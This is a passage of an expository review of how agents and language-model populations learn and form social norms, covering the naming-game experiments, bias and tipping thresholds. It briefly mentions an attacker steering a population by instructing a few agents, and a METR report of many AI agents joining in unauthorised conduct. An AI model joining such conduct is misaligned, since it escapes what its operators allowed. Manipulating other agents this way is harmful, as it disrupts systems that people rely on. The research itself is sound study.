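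An agent complies with a norm when the internal penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the probability that the norm exists, exceeds the gain from breaking it. If a violation would gain the agent 4 units and the internal penalty is 5, it complies when its belief in the norm is above 0.8. Its behaviour can therefore change when either the belief or the penalty changes. Calculating this for every combination of norms would take too long, so the agents in the experiments used shortcuts. Some followed every norm they considered sufficiently probable. Others drew a set of norms at random, favouring the more probable ones, and followed that set for a while.

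In the main learning experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It started with 68 candidate rules and had 300 time steps to learn. By the end, it had acquired 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it had acquired were real, which works out to about four real norms among roughly 13 rules.

Some of the false rules came from coincidences. For example, newcomers concluded that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The cleaner kept the river below that level, so nobody had a chance to move under those conditions. Other false rules overlapped with real ones, such as an obligation to clean at 40% dirt when the actual threshold was 30%. Newcomers updated each rule as if it were the only one, so they couldn't discard a rule when another already explained the same behavior.

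The newcomer also failed to learn a real norm, that farmers must pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, and the newcomer mistook this for the absence of a duty to pay. After 300 steps, its average confidence in the obligation was only 0.4.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that trial-and-error learners need. But their newcomer began with a fairly accurate model of its world and a list of rules that included the right answers, so part of the difference comes from what the designers supplied. None of the experiments used sanctions. Agents complied because the designers gave them internal penalties for violations, so the results concern how agents learn norms, not why they would obey them.

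When the agents followed the five norms, their total reward kept growing and few apple fields dried up, whereas many dried up when the experienced agents followed no norms.

Another experiment tested whether norms survive the loss of experienced members. Six agents had limited lifespans, and a newcomer with the same role replaced each one that died. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps. Everyone followed the ban, so a newcomer could learn it from five others, but only one other agent shared its role and could demonstrate that role's duties. Agents also drew a new set of rules every 10 steps and abandoned a job midway if the new set left out the obligation to do it, which gave the next newcomer even less to observe.

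Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also put three newcomers together without any experienced agents. The newcomers still converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. Each tried out rules it half believed in, and the others took its behaviour as evidence because they assumed it knew the norms.

### From calculation to habit

An agent that knows a norm may still calculate each time whether to follow it. EMIL-I-A, an agent design from 2015, shows how an agent could stop calculating and internalise the norm. Its designers treat internalisation as a matter of degree. In the deepest form, a person complies without thinking, like a driver who brakes at a red light. EMIL-I-A models an earlier stage, where following the norm becomes a goal in itself.

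An EMIL-I-A agent gives each norm a salience between 0 and 1, which represents how important and active the norm seems in the agent's group. Salience rises when the agent follows the norm, sees others follow it or sees someone defend it. It falls when the agent breaks the norm or sees a violation go unpunished. A fine with a message about the norm has three times the weight of a fine alone, because onlookers can more easily tell that it enforces a norm.

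At first, the agent complies only if it considers the risk of punishment high enough. Once the norm's salience has reached 1 and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row, it internalises the norm and complies automatically. It stops doing so only if the norm's salience falls to 0 and a competing norm has become more salient. The agent may know the exact rule throughout, so internalisation mainly changes how strongly the norm binds it.

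The designers tested EMIL-I-A in a simulated market where 50 agents provided services to one another. Providing a service kept an agent busy for a while, so a selfish agent would request services without supplying any. One of the two competing norms was to share a service whenever someone asked, and the other was to share it only if the agent could still provide high quality.

When services had unlimited capacity and users accepted low quality, agents internalised the norm of always sharing. In a longer test of 20,000 steps, the designers changed the services' capacity or the users' demands three times, and each time agents switched to the norm that suited the new conditions. When capacity declined gradually instead, agents switched slowly and began to abandon the old norm only after about 8,000 steps.

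The designers then mixed EMIL-I-A agents with selfish agents that learned by reinforcement. The percentage of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of EMIL-I-A agents, but this doesn't show that internalisation caused the improvement. The EMIL-I-A agents knew both norms from the start and decided whether to punish others without considering what they would lose by it. The selfish agents knew no norms and never punished anyone. A fairer test would also include agents that knew and enforced the norms but continued to calculate. The designers acknowledge that their experiments don't show that internalisation saves computing time, which was one of their reasons for proposing it.

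The agents also couldn't discover the norms on their own. When no agent knew the norms at the start, none ever stated them and the group never recognised them. The group could recognise the norms if 10% of the agents knew them at the start.

EMIL-I-A agents can break an internalised norm in an emergency, just as a driver with a green light stops for an ambulance. But other agents treat the exception as an unpunished violation, which lowers the norm's salience. If emergencies are frequent, agents go back to calculating whether to comply, even though no agent has rejected the norm. To avoid this, they would have to recognise why another agent broke the norm.

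### Adjusting to people

A social norm can be clear in general but vague in its details. Most people agree that a stranger should keep a suitable distance during a conversation, but what counts as suitable depends on the culture and the person. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a system that lets a robot adjust its interpretation of vague terms like "suitable".

SONAR extends the belief-desire-intention model with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A distance of 2 metres might be "medium" to a degree of 0.7 and "low" to a degree of 0.5. A robot could have a rule to keep a medium distance in sociable situations. It measures the distances it encounters in such situations and, once it has enough data, adjusts the meaning of "medium". It moves the centre of the range that counts as fully medium towards the average measurement, and the width of the range towards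 the standard deviation, a measure of how much the distances vary. If people stand 1.2 metres apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the robot would ideally treat distances from 1.1 to 1.3 metres as fully medium.

This procedure changes the robot's belief about what a rule requires in practice, but it doesn't add or remove rules. It also assumes that the norm matches people's average behaviour, which can fail if a room contains two groups with different customs. For example, if half the people stand 0.6 metres apart and the other half stand 1.4 metres apart, the average is 1 metre and the standard deviation is 0.4 metres. The robot would then settle on 0.8 to 1.2 metres, which suits neither group.

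Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested SONAR with 25 adults at Delft University of Technology. Each person talked to two versions of a small humanoid robot called Nao, one that used SONAR and one that was a chatbot without awareness of norms. Among other tasks, participants greeted the robot, put on a captain's hat to see whether it would defer to them, and told it a secret. Participants found the SONAR version more enjoyable and trusted it more. But the SONAR version also took the initiative, for example by asking for the person's name, and the chatbot didn't, so the study can't show how much of the preference was due to the norms.

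The robot also didn't learn any norms during these conversations. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad switched off norm adaptation because it would have required several sessions with each person. They tested it separately in simulations, where SONAR learned suitable behaviour for different societies from relatively little data. No one has yet tested whether people would notice or welcome the adjustments.

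People can also correct a robot directly, so it doesn't have to treat average behaviour as the norm. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), a simulated robot used teachers' instructions and their evaluations of its actions to estimate which behaviour they wanted. It learned to reach its destination with few norm violations, and it learned faster when teachers told it which rooms were acceptable instead of how to move through each room.

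Still, a teacher may have unusual preferences, and the robot would learn those as norms. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose involving the wider community before and after training. Designers would first study which norms people hold, then train the robot and ask community members to judge its conduct. They would repeat the process as needed.

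### Language models as a source of candidate norms

All of these methods depend on designers to supply much of what the agent can learn, such as a list of candidate norms, a grammar or a set of fuzzy rules. A language model could reduce this work because its training text describes many human customs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using one to judge whether an action complies with a norm written in ordinary language, as in Constitutional AI, which trains a model with written principles. They also suggest using one to translate legal documents into formal rules, or to estimate how probable different norms are before the agent has observed anything.

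A good initial estimate would save the agent time. In the earlier example, N started with a belief of 0.2 and needed two scoldings to reach 0.9. If a language model supplied an initial belief of 0.6, one scolding would be enough. But if such a norm never appeared in the model's training text and the model put the probability at 0.01, N would need four. If the initial probability were zero, no amount of evidence could change it.

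A language model might also infer norms itself from a description of how a group behaves. To test this, researchers would need groups with unfamiliar norms, since a model could identify queueing as a norm without using the description. They might describe an invented office where the last person to arrive is served first and colleagues scold anyone who insists on the usual order. If the model identifies this rule with the description but not without it, it has learned from the evidence. The description should also include harmless habits that everyone shares, such as carrying an umbrella in the rain. A model that classifies these as norms would be making the same mistake as the newcomer that thought nobody was allowed to move beside a dirty river.

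## How norms form among many learning agents

A newcomer can learn norms from a group's experienced members, but only if the group already has norms. Research on norm emergence examines whether many learning agents, put together without a shared norm, develop one.

### A convention from chance meetings

In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau (2007) proposed a simple experiment that later studies have extended. Agents play the same game repeatedly, each time with a different member of the population. They can't adapt to one partner's habits, so it isn't obvious that they will learn anything useful.

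*Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) uses a game in which two drivers meet and each chooses a side of the road. Each driver gets a payoff of 4 if they choose the same side and −1 if they don't.

| | B drives left | B drives right |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives left** | 4, 4 | −1, −1 |
| **A drives right** | −1, −1 | 4, 4 |

Suppose A uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and starts with an estimate of 0 for each side. If A drives left and meets another left driver, its estimate for left rises to 0.4. A collision with a right driver then lowers the estimate only to 0.26, so A still prefers left. The estimate would fall below 0 only after four collisions in a row.

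A's payoff from driving left depends on what the other agents do. If a share *q* of the population drives left, driving left earns an average of 4*q* − (1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 1, and driving right earns 4 − 5*q*. When *q* is one half, both earn 1.5. If the share of left drivers rises to 55% by chance, left earns 1.75 and right earns 1.25, so more agents learn to drive left. At 80%, left earns 3 and right earns nothing. A small early majority therefore tends to grow, which strengthens the incentive to join it.

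Mukherjee and colleagues placed 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid and considered a convention established once the average payoff reached 3.5. The agents could not average 4 because they kept exploring, with a probability of 0.1 at each choice for the Q-learners. (If an exploring agent picks a side at random, a fully settled population averages about 3.5.)

Populations whose agents all used the same learning method settled on a convention, but at very different speeds. Q-learners took about 100 iterations. Agents that used WoLF-PHC, a method that gradually adjusts the probability of each action, took about 1,000. Agents that used fictitious play, which responds to how often others have chosen each side, took about 50,000. Left and right won about equally often, as expected when the payoffs favour neither.

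### Group size, neighbours and agents that never learn

Chance gives a large population a proportionally smaller initial majority. If every agent first picks a side of the road at random, the share driving on the left typically differs from one half by about 10 percentage points among 25 agents and by 0.5 points among 10,000. The smaller lead delays a convention only slightly, because the lead grows in proportion to its size. If it grows by half in each round, the group of 10,000 needs seven or eight rounds to reach the lead that the group of 25 had at the start.

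The pattern of meetings can matter more than the number of agents. Sen and Airiau found that two groups could settle on different conventions if their members rarely met. On the grid used by Mukherjee and colleagues, agents that met only their four adjacent neighbours settled faster than agents that could meet anyone. They dealt with the same neighbours more often and encountered fewer kinds of behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues had thought that small neighbourhoods might lead to different conventions in different places.

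This result may not hold for other networks, since a border between two conventions can be stable. For example, suppose everyone on the western half of a grid drives left and everyone on the eastern half drives right. A left driver next to the border has three neighbours who drive left and one who drives right. It earns an average of 2.75 by driving left and would earn 0.25 by driving right, so it has no reason to change. Likewise, a right driver next to the border has no reason to change.

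Villatoro Segura (2011), in *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies*, found that what he calls self-reinforcing structures delay the spread of a single convention. He sped up convergence by letting agents change their connections or observe others, using only local information. These methods were especially useful in networks where a few agents have far more connections than the rest.

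A few agents that never learn can also influence which convention the population adopts. In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau replaced up to four of the 225 learners with agents that always drove on the right. One such agent did not change the speed of convergence. Two or three sped it up, and four, less than 2% of the population, sped it up further.

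Another experiment included one agent that always drove on the left and one that always drove on the right. The researchers expected each agent's neighbours to adopt its side, but in the runs shown, the whole population moved towards driving on the right, including the learners near the agent that drove on the left. A learner's other neighbours were mostly learners too, and together they influenced it more than a single agent that never changed sides.

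These fixed agents had an easy task because the other agents had not yet settled on a convention. Once all the learners drive on the left, a learner that meets fixed right drivers 2% of the time averages 3.9 by staying on the left and −0.9 by switching to the right. Overturning an established convention therefore usually takes a much larger minority.

### When someone has to enforce the norm

In *Engineering the emergence of norms*, Haynes, Luck and colleagues point out that a convention can become a norm if the group values conformity and starts to punish those who deviate. A norm that agents gain by breaking usually needs enforcement from the start.

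On the shared network link, if a share *r* of programs restrain themselves, restraint earns an average of 3*r* and grabbing earns 1 + 4*r*. Grabbing earns more at every value of *r*, so even a large early majority of restrained programs will shrink as they learn.

Punishment can change this. Suppose half of the restrained programs fine any grabber they meet 6 units. A grabber then loses an average of 3*r*, and restraint is better when *r* is above one half. As on the road, whichever behaviour has the early majority on the link now tends to spread. But this result depends on the punishers continuing to punish even when doing so lowers their own payoff.

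Savarimuthu and colleagues simulated this problem with 100 agents in a park, half of them litterers. An agent gained 0.5 by littering and lost 0.5 by not littering, and each act of littering cost everyone 0.01. Some non-litterers punished litterers. Each litterer reformed after a fixed number of punishments, from 0 to 9 depending on how stubborn it was. Agents started with a score of 100 and switched strategy if it fell below 50.

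When punishing lowered the punisher's score by only 0.01, littering died out if 25% or 50% of agents were punishers. With 10%, littering declined at first, but the few punishers lost so much from punishing that they reached the minimum score and started littering too, and eventually every agent littered.

The cost of each punishment also affected the outcome. With 25% punishers, the norm against littering succeeded at a cost of 0.1 but failed at 1 and 10. At 0.5, some runs ended with a clean park and others with a dirty one.

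Savarimuthu and colleagues gave agents public information through a kind of newspaper that reported how dirty the park was. When littering passed a threshold, agents that neither littered nor normally punished could join in punishing litterers. The norm then succeeded even with 10% regular punishers and a cost of 0.1, a combination that otherwise led to a park full of litterers.

The designers built much of this result into the simulation. They decided who would punish and how many punishments would change a litterer's mind, rather than letting the agents learn these things from their rewards. The payoffs are also odd for a norm supposed to benefit society. Littering gives an agent 1 more than holding back and takes a total of 1 from the 100 agents, so a clean park is no better in total than a dirty one. The simulation still shows how a norm can collapse when too few agents share the burden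 of enforcing it.

### Learning to punish with the help of a pointless rule

Agents that learn by reinforcement may have to learn to punish norm violations as well as to comply with norms. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) studies this in a foraging game where poisonous berries make an agent ill only after a delay.

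Poisonous berries make an agent ill only after a delay, so it is hard for the agent to learn which berry was responsible. If it has eaten 30 other berries by the time it falls ill and its reward drops, any of the berries could be the cause. This credit-assignment problem is easier to solve when other agents punish the eating of poisonous berries, because the penalty follows soon after the action. Köster and colleagues found that agents benefited from such a taboo.

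Agents learned to punish violations and obey taboos faster and more reliably when a taboo against a harmless berry was added to the useful one. By itself, the added taboo only deprives agents of food.

One likely reason is that agents get more practice at punishing violations. Suppose an agent has to see 50 violations before it reliably punishes them, and sees someone eat a poisonous berry once every 100 steps. It needs 5,000 steps to learn. If agents also eat the harmless forbidden berry equally often, it sees 50 violations in 2,500 steps. This helps with the poisonous berry only if what the agent learns about punishing one violation carries over to the other.

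Agents with a pointless rule against eating a harmless food did better in the middle stages of learning. The advantage probably doesn't last, because once agents have mastered the useful taboo, they gain nothing from more practice and still have to avoid the harmless food.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already shown formally that groups with more pointless rules achieve higher payoffs if those rules cost nothing. The title suggests that such rules could help even agents that already know how to punish, by making it easier to see whether a group enforces its rules.

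For example, a newcomer wants to know whether a group would punish a thief, but thefts are rare. It thinks the group is equally likely to punish 90% of all violations or only 10%. If the group also has a rule about hats, which someone breaks every day, the newcomer can watch whether those violations are punished. After seeing two violations, both punished, it is about 99% sure that the group is the kind that punishes 90%. The inference fails if the group cares about hats but ignores theft. The assumption that agents lose nothing by obeying the hat rule also matters, because in the foraging game they give up food to obey such a rule.

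### Learning what the group disapproves of

Agents may also have to learn which behaviour to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn this from one another. Each agent can see every sanction in the population but otherwise learns on its own, without access to other agents' rewards or decision rules. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that sanctions may be the only public information when agents have different owners.

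Each agent has a classifier that learns to label behaviour as approved or disapproved, and a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group. The agents help to create the norm they are learning, because each agent's sanctions become evidence for the others, whereas an observer that uses Bayesian inference identifies a norm that already exists.

Suppose early in training, agents happen to punish 30% of programs that grab bandwidth and 10% of those that hold back. The classifiers learn that grabbing attracts more disapproval. Agents inclined to punish with the group then punish grabbing more often, say 50% of the time, which makes the next round of evidence clearer. The initial difference could be accidental, and if it had been reversed, the same process could have produced a norm against restraint.

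Vinitsky and colleagues show that norms emerge in populations that contain these agents, and examine when the norms help them reach socially beneficial outcomes. However, the motivation to punish with the group removes part of the original problem. In the park, punishment collapsed because it left the punishers worse off. An agent that values agreement with the group has a reason to punish anyway, but its designer gave it that reason. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can learn what to punish than that they would learn to value punishing.

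### Language models agree on a name

In the naming game, which closely resembles the road experiment, pairs of agents try to choose the same name for something. Researchers have run it with people and with simple programs. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*.

The experiments usually used 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's instructions included its last five interactions and the goal of maximising its own score. The instructions described a game between two players and didn't mention a wider population. The models received no further training, so an agent could learn only from the history in its instructions.

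Agents reached agreement on a single letter with all four models tested. With three of the models, this happened within 15 population rounds, a measure of time adjusted for group size. It took longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed at a similar speed, and agents could settle on one letter even when choosing from the whole alphabet.

The shared letter is a convention, like driving on the left, though Flint Ashery and colleagues sometimes call it a norm. The experiment therefore doesn't show that language models would develop a norm of restraint on the shared link.

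### A bias that the first choice does not reveal

In the road experiment, left and right became the norm about equally often, but the language models settled on some letters more often than others. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which individual agents strongly preferred from the beginning. The imbalance also appeared when individual agents had no measurable preference.

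Flint Ashery and colleagues studied this with only two letters, Q and M. The table shows how often agents with no history chose M and how many of 40 populations settled on M. It also shows how many committed agents, which always use the other letter, were needed to overturn an established convention.

| Model | First choices of M | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
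|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time at first, yet every population settled on it. The evidence that populations favor one letter is much weaker for Claude than for the other models. Claude's populations split 26 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely to win. Claude's conventions were also equally easy to overturn in either direction.

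The bias comes from how agents respond to their histories. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But an agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall. This small majority then grows for the same reason as the early majority of left drivers.

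An agent with no history does not show the bias, but testers can find it in a single agent by giving it histories to respond to, so it is a little misleading to say that individual agents lack it. Testers would still need to know which histories are common in a population. After one interaction, for instance, Llama 3.1 agents leaned slightly towards Q, so a test that stopped there would have predicted the wrong winner.

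Flint Ashery and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They shuffled the order of the letters for every choice and found similar biases with random strings and with differently worded instructions. A version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions also developed a bias. But the strength of the bias depends on the names. Llama 3 populations chose F in 24 of 40 runs when the names were F and J, and chose Alice in every run when the names were Alice and Bob.

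### How many committed agents it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues tried to overturn a convention by starting with populations in which every agent remembered only one letter, then adding agents that always used the other. With too few of these committed agents, the population stayed mixed. Once their number reached a threshold, all the other agents adopted their letter.

Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. The thresholds for language models varied far more. One committed agent among 48 could switch a Llama 3 population from Q to M, but switching it back took six. (These groups were larger than the others, and agents remembered three interactions instead of five.) Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Overturning M in a Llama 2 population took 16 committed agents out of 24, a two-thirds majority.

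A convention's stability therefore depends on the model and on the alternative convention, so an operator can't rely on a single percentage to judge how many disruptive agents a system can tolerate. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit these thresholds by feeding instructions to a few agents. They used only models from 2024 or earlier, and the differences between those models give little basis for predicting how newer ones would behave.

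### Whether the models remember the game

A language model's training data may include descriptions of the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents could be reproducing published findings instead of forming conventions spontaneously.

Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would converge globally. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that the game would settle on one choice, though many did. Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a success, the program keeps only the matching name in an agent's list. This makes the agent more likely to use that name again, so they consider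 agreement a trivial result.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, reply that the models knew how two players could agree, which is different from knowing how a population would. When they asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. In a large group, always repeating the first successful choice would prevent agreement. If 12 agents stuck to Q and 12 to M, more than half of their random meetings would fail, however long they played.

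This reply doesn't completely remove the objection. Without knowing anything about populations, an agent could have learned a slightly different rule from its training text, which is to repeat a choice after a match and switch after a mismatch. Llama 3.1 followed this rule almost perfectly. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that prior knowledge might suggest such a strategy, but they don't consider this a problem because agents still have to adapt to the partners they meet.

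The other results are harder to explain by recall. A model that had memorised the usual outcome of coordination games would keep an established convention, yet committed agents could overturn it, and Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without them. Neither knowledge of the game nor the updating rule, which treats both letters the same way, explains why M should beat Q. Because recall could explain the agreement, it is weak evidence that language models discover conventions for themselves, but the bias and the thresholds do seem to arise from their interactions.

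The objection may be more serious for other games. In informal tests in early 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that most models playing the Ultimatum game described their choices as based on published research. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, but it would also have to represent something worth studying about human behaviour. They note that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games.

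### Networks, and what counts as emergence

Flint Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random, but real agents are likely to deal with some partners more than others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) and *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) examine this in networks of language models. As their titles indicate, both conclude that network structure affects whether agents agree. The second also links network structure to the formation of cliques, similar to the separate groups of drivers with different conventions.

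*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that network structure and movement affect conventions in simulations with agents simpler than language models. It accepts that language models form conventions and can tip from one to another, but calls simulations with them an "emerging but still unreliable methodology" because the models behave inconsistently and have biases. There is good reason to use both kinds of agent. Researchers can remove any mechanism from a simple simulation and see what changes, but they can't use it to learn which biases a particular language model has.

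Researchers also use different thresholds for deciding that a norm has emerged. Savarimuthu and colleagues required every agent to behave the same way and noted that other studies accepted anything from 70% agreement upwards. Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions succeeded. A population in which 80% of agents agree would therefore count as having a norm in some studies but not in others.

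*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) treats norm emergence as a process with several dimensions and sets no single threshold for it. It also criticises experiments that build norm-related components into language-model agents, because these can show that agents follow norms but provide little evidence that the agents would develop norms without those components. It proposes removing possible mechanisms one at a time to test, for example, whether a norm survives when agents no longer know what others do, or when they no longer know what others think they ought to do.

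A common behaviour isn't necessarily a norm, because the same behaviour can have different causes. If most agents in a group start copying restricted records, each may have found independently that this is the quickest way to finish its task. They may also be imitating one another, or they may expect the others to object if they refuse. Only the last case involves a norm. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many, but not all, of the agents in a large group had joined in unauthorised conduct. That alone doesn't show that they had formed a norm.

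## Whether adapting to norms amounts to social intelligence

Many people would call it socially intelligent for an agent to learn a group's norms and revise its beliefs when the group changes. Boman and Verhagen linked social intelligence and norm adaptation more closely in the title of their 1998 paper, *Social Intelligence as Norm Adaptation*. If the two are the same thing, a designer who builds a good enough norm learner has built a socially intelligent agent.

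### The claim and its setting

*Publications for Harko Verhagen* lists the paper among the contributions to Socially Situated Intelligence, a workshop held in Zürich in August 1998. The editors of the proceedings, Edmonds and Dautenhahn (1998), also gave a paper there, *The Contribution of Society to the Construction of Individual Intelligence*. They argued that an individual's intelligence has to be situated in a society, much as a robot is situated in its physical surroundings. Their evidence included the way children learn language, autism, the complexity of society and the social intelligence hypothesis, which holds that human intelligence first evolved to solve social problems and only later extended to others.

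Edmonds and Dautenhahn make a claim about where intelligence comes from. A child may need other people to learn arithmetic, but that doesn't make arithmetic a form of norm adaptation. Someone could therefore accept Edmonds and Dautenhahn's whole argument and still reject the equation of social intelligence with norm adaptation in Boman and Verhagen's title.

Boman and Verhagen may have defended it differently, but an argument for it could run like this:

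1. Norms govern social life.
2. Norms differ between groups and change over time.
3. An agent succeeds socially only if it keeps track of the norms around it.
4. Therefore norm adaptation is social intelligence, or at least its core.

The first two premises are fairly safe. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Heyes (2023) observes that rules cover most of what people do, down to how much eye contact is appropriate with a superior, and that their content varies widely between cultures. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) hold that no human community can exist without norms, and conclude that robots entering human societies must conform to them. That conclusion is close to the third premise, but keeping track of norms matters more in some places than in others. Heyes cites research that contrasts "tight" cultures, such as Japan, which have many strict norms and tolerate little deviance,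 with "loose" ones, such as the Netherlands. A newcomer who misses a norm will presumably face worse consequences in a tight culture.

The last step of the argument is the weak one, because the three premises, even if true, show at most that norm adaptation is necessary for social intelligence. Seeing the road is necessary for driving in the same way, but someone who can see the road may still be unable to drive. On the weak reading of the thesis, norm adaptation is only necessary, while on the strong reading it is also sufficient, so any agent that adapts well to norms is socially intelligent whatever else it lacks. The strong reading needs a further premise, that nothing else is required.

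### Four agents that test the thesis

The table describes four agents that fit the thesis badly in different ways.

| | Knows the group's norms | Follows them | Understands other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ant** | no | no norms to follow | no |
| **Copying newcomer** | yes | always | no |
| **Manipulator** | yes | only when it pays | yes |
| **Reformer** | yes | except for one bad norm | yes |

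Ants divide labour and find food together, apparently without norms. If this counted as social intelligence, the weak reading would be false. In *Ants don't have Friends*, Dautenhahn gives a reason not to count it. She contrasts anonymous societies, such as those of social insects, with individualised societies, such as those of primates. Members of an anonymous society don't recognise one another as individuals. If someone takes a bee from a hive, the other bees don't search for it. Members of an individualised society form alliances and lasting relationships, and Dautenhahn thinks social intelligence develops in small groups of this kind.

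Insects might have norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats norm cognition in other animals as a matter of debate, and Heyes mentions that wasps react aggressively to members of their species that fail to cooperate, which looks like enforcement. But the thesis is about adaptation, so an inherited reaction isn't enough. The wasps would have to learn to attack for different offences in different nests.

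Dautenhahn's contrast also counts against the strong reading. She points out that when human groups grow too large for everyone to know everyone, people manage them with roles, uniforms and set forms of greeting. These devices, which are mostly norms or depend on norms, let strangers deal with each other, as does queueing. An agent could master all of this without forming personal relationships or even being able to tell one member of the group from another.

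The copying newcomer is a more direct counterexample. Suppose a newcomer learns an office's custom of singing to people on their birthdays, and sings to a colleague whose father died that morning. A defender of the strong reading could reply that the newcomer has missed another norm, that one doesn't sing to the bereaved. But to apply that norm, the newcomer has to notice that the colleague is grieving, perhaps before she has told anyone. Many norms have conditions like this, which concern what other people feel, want or know. The newcomer's rules are therefore not enough unless it also understands people well enough to recognise these conditions. The defender could say that recognising them is part of norm adaptation, but that makes the thesis true by broadening the term to cover most of what people mean by social intelligence.

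Evidence from neurology suggests that a person can still know social norms but lose the ability to get on in society. Dautenhahn describes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to specific areas of the brain. The patients could still reason and knew which behaviour was appropriate in which situation, but they couldn't apply this knowledge in real life, and their decisions no longer served them well. Dautenhahn, who bases social understanding on empathy, attributes this to the loss of the feelings that make one option matter more than another. The cases don't prove that explanation. They also differ from the newcomer's case, because the newcomer follows the rules and the patients often couldn't.

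A manipulator can be socially skilled without accepting any norms. He does colleagues small favours because he knows they will feel obliged to return larger ones, and he picks people who are too embarrassed to complain. He follows norms when it is useful, since nobody would trust a man who shouted over others and ignored every greeting. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) reports the sociologist Göran Therborn's view that normative action comes from wanting to do the right thing rather than wanting the action's results. By that standard, the manipulator never acts normatively.

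The manipulator's beliefs about the norms are accurate and up to date, probably more so than those of his victims. If adapting to norms requires only such beliefs, he fits the thesis. If it also requires accepting the norms, he is socially intelligent without adapting, and the weak reading is false. Whether his victims eventually find him out depends on how often he moves on and how well people share information, not on his abilities, so being found out would not show that he lacks intelligence.

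A reformer works in a crew of eleven that has a norm against reporting injuries to the safety inspector. Silence spares each of the other ten members 1 unit of trouble, but an unreported fault will do 30 units of harm to the next injured worker. She reports the fault. The test of joint benefit and joint loss permits this, because the harm she prevents (30) is greater than the total trouble she causes the others (10). If norm adaptation means conforming to the group, she fails at it. But she may be the most socially skilled member of the crew if she predicts who will be angry, finds an ally first and waits until after a near miss, when people are ready to listen.

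A broader definition of adaptation can include her, since agents in the normative systems that Boella and colleagues define can also modify norms, within limits. She would then be adapting the norm's content, but so would someone who used the same tact to persuade the crew to adopt a worse norm. An account of intelligence can accept this, since people can use their skills for bad ends. But it means that her good reasons don't contribute to her social intelligence, and that a tactless colleague with the same reasons would be equally right but less socially intelligent.

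The case of the newcomer is a counterexample to the strong reading. The weak reading is consistent with the cases of the manipulator and the reformer only if norm adaptation means keeping an accurate, current belief about the group's norms. That is a much weaker claim than the title suggests, and it doesn't imply that a socially intelligent agent will behave well.

### Other accounts of social intelligence

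One rival account focuses on other minds. The anthropologist Goody (1998) initially defines social intelligence as "the cognitive modelling of the contingencies of social interaction", which roughly means working out how others will respond to what one does. As expected, this account implies that the newcomer lacks social intelligence, while the manipulator and the reformer have it. Ants presumably lack it too.

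Modelling minds isn't sufficient either. A visitor at a dinner abroad may see from the host's face that he has given offence without knowing what he did wrong. Goody allows for this by saying that people's mental models draw on their society's shared picture of how the world is. Norms can also save people the effort of modelling one another. If each of 40 passengers on a bus modelled the other 39, there would be 1,560 models. A practice of letting people off before getting on replaces these with one shared expectation. *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices* (2018) takes this approach. Its agents use a rule of thumb that distinguishes only between self and group, and they reason about particular minds only when the usual practice doesn't settle what to do.

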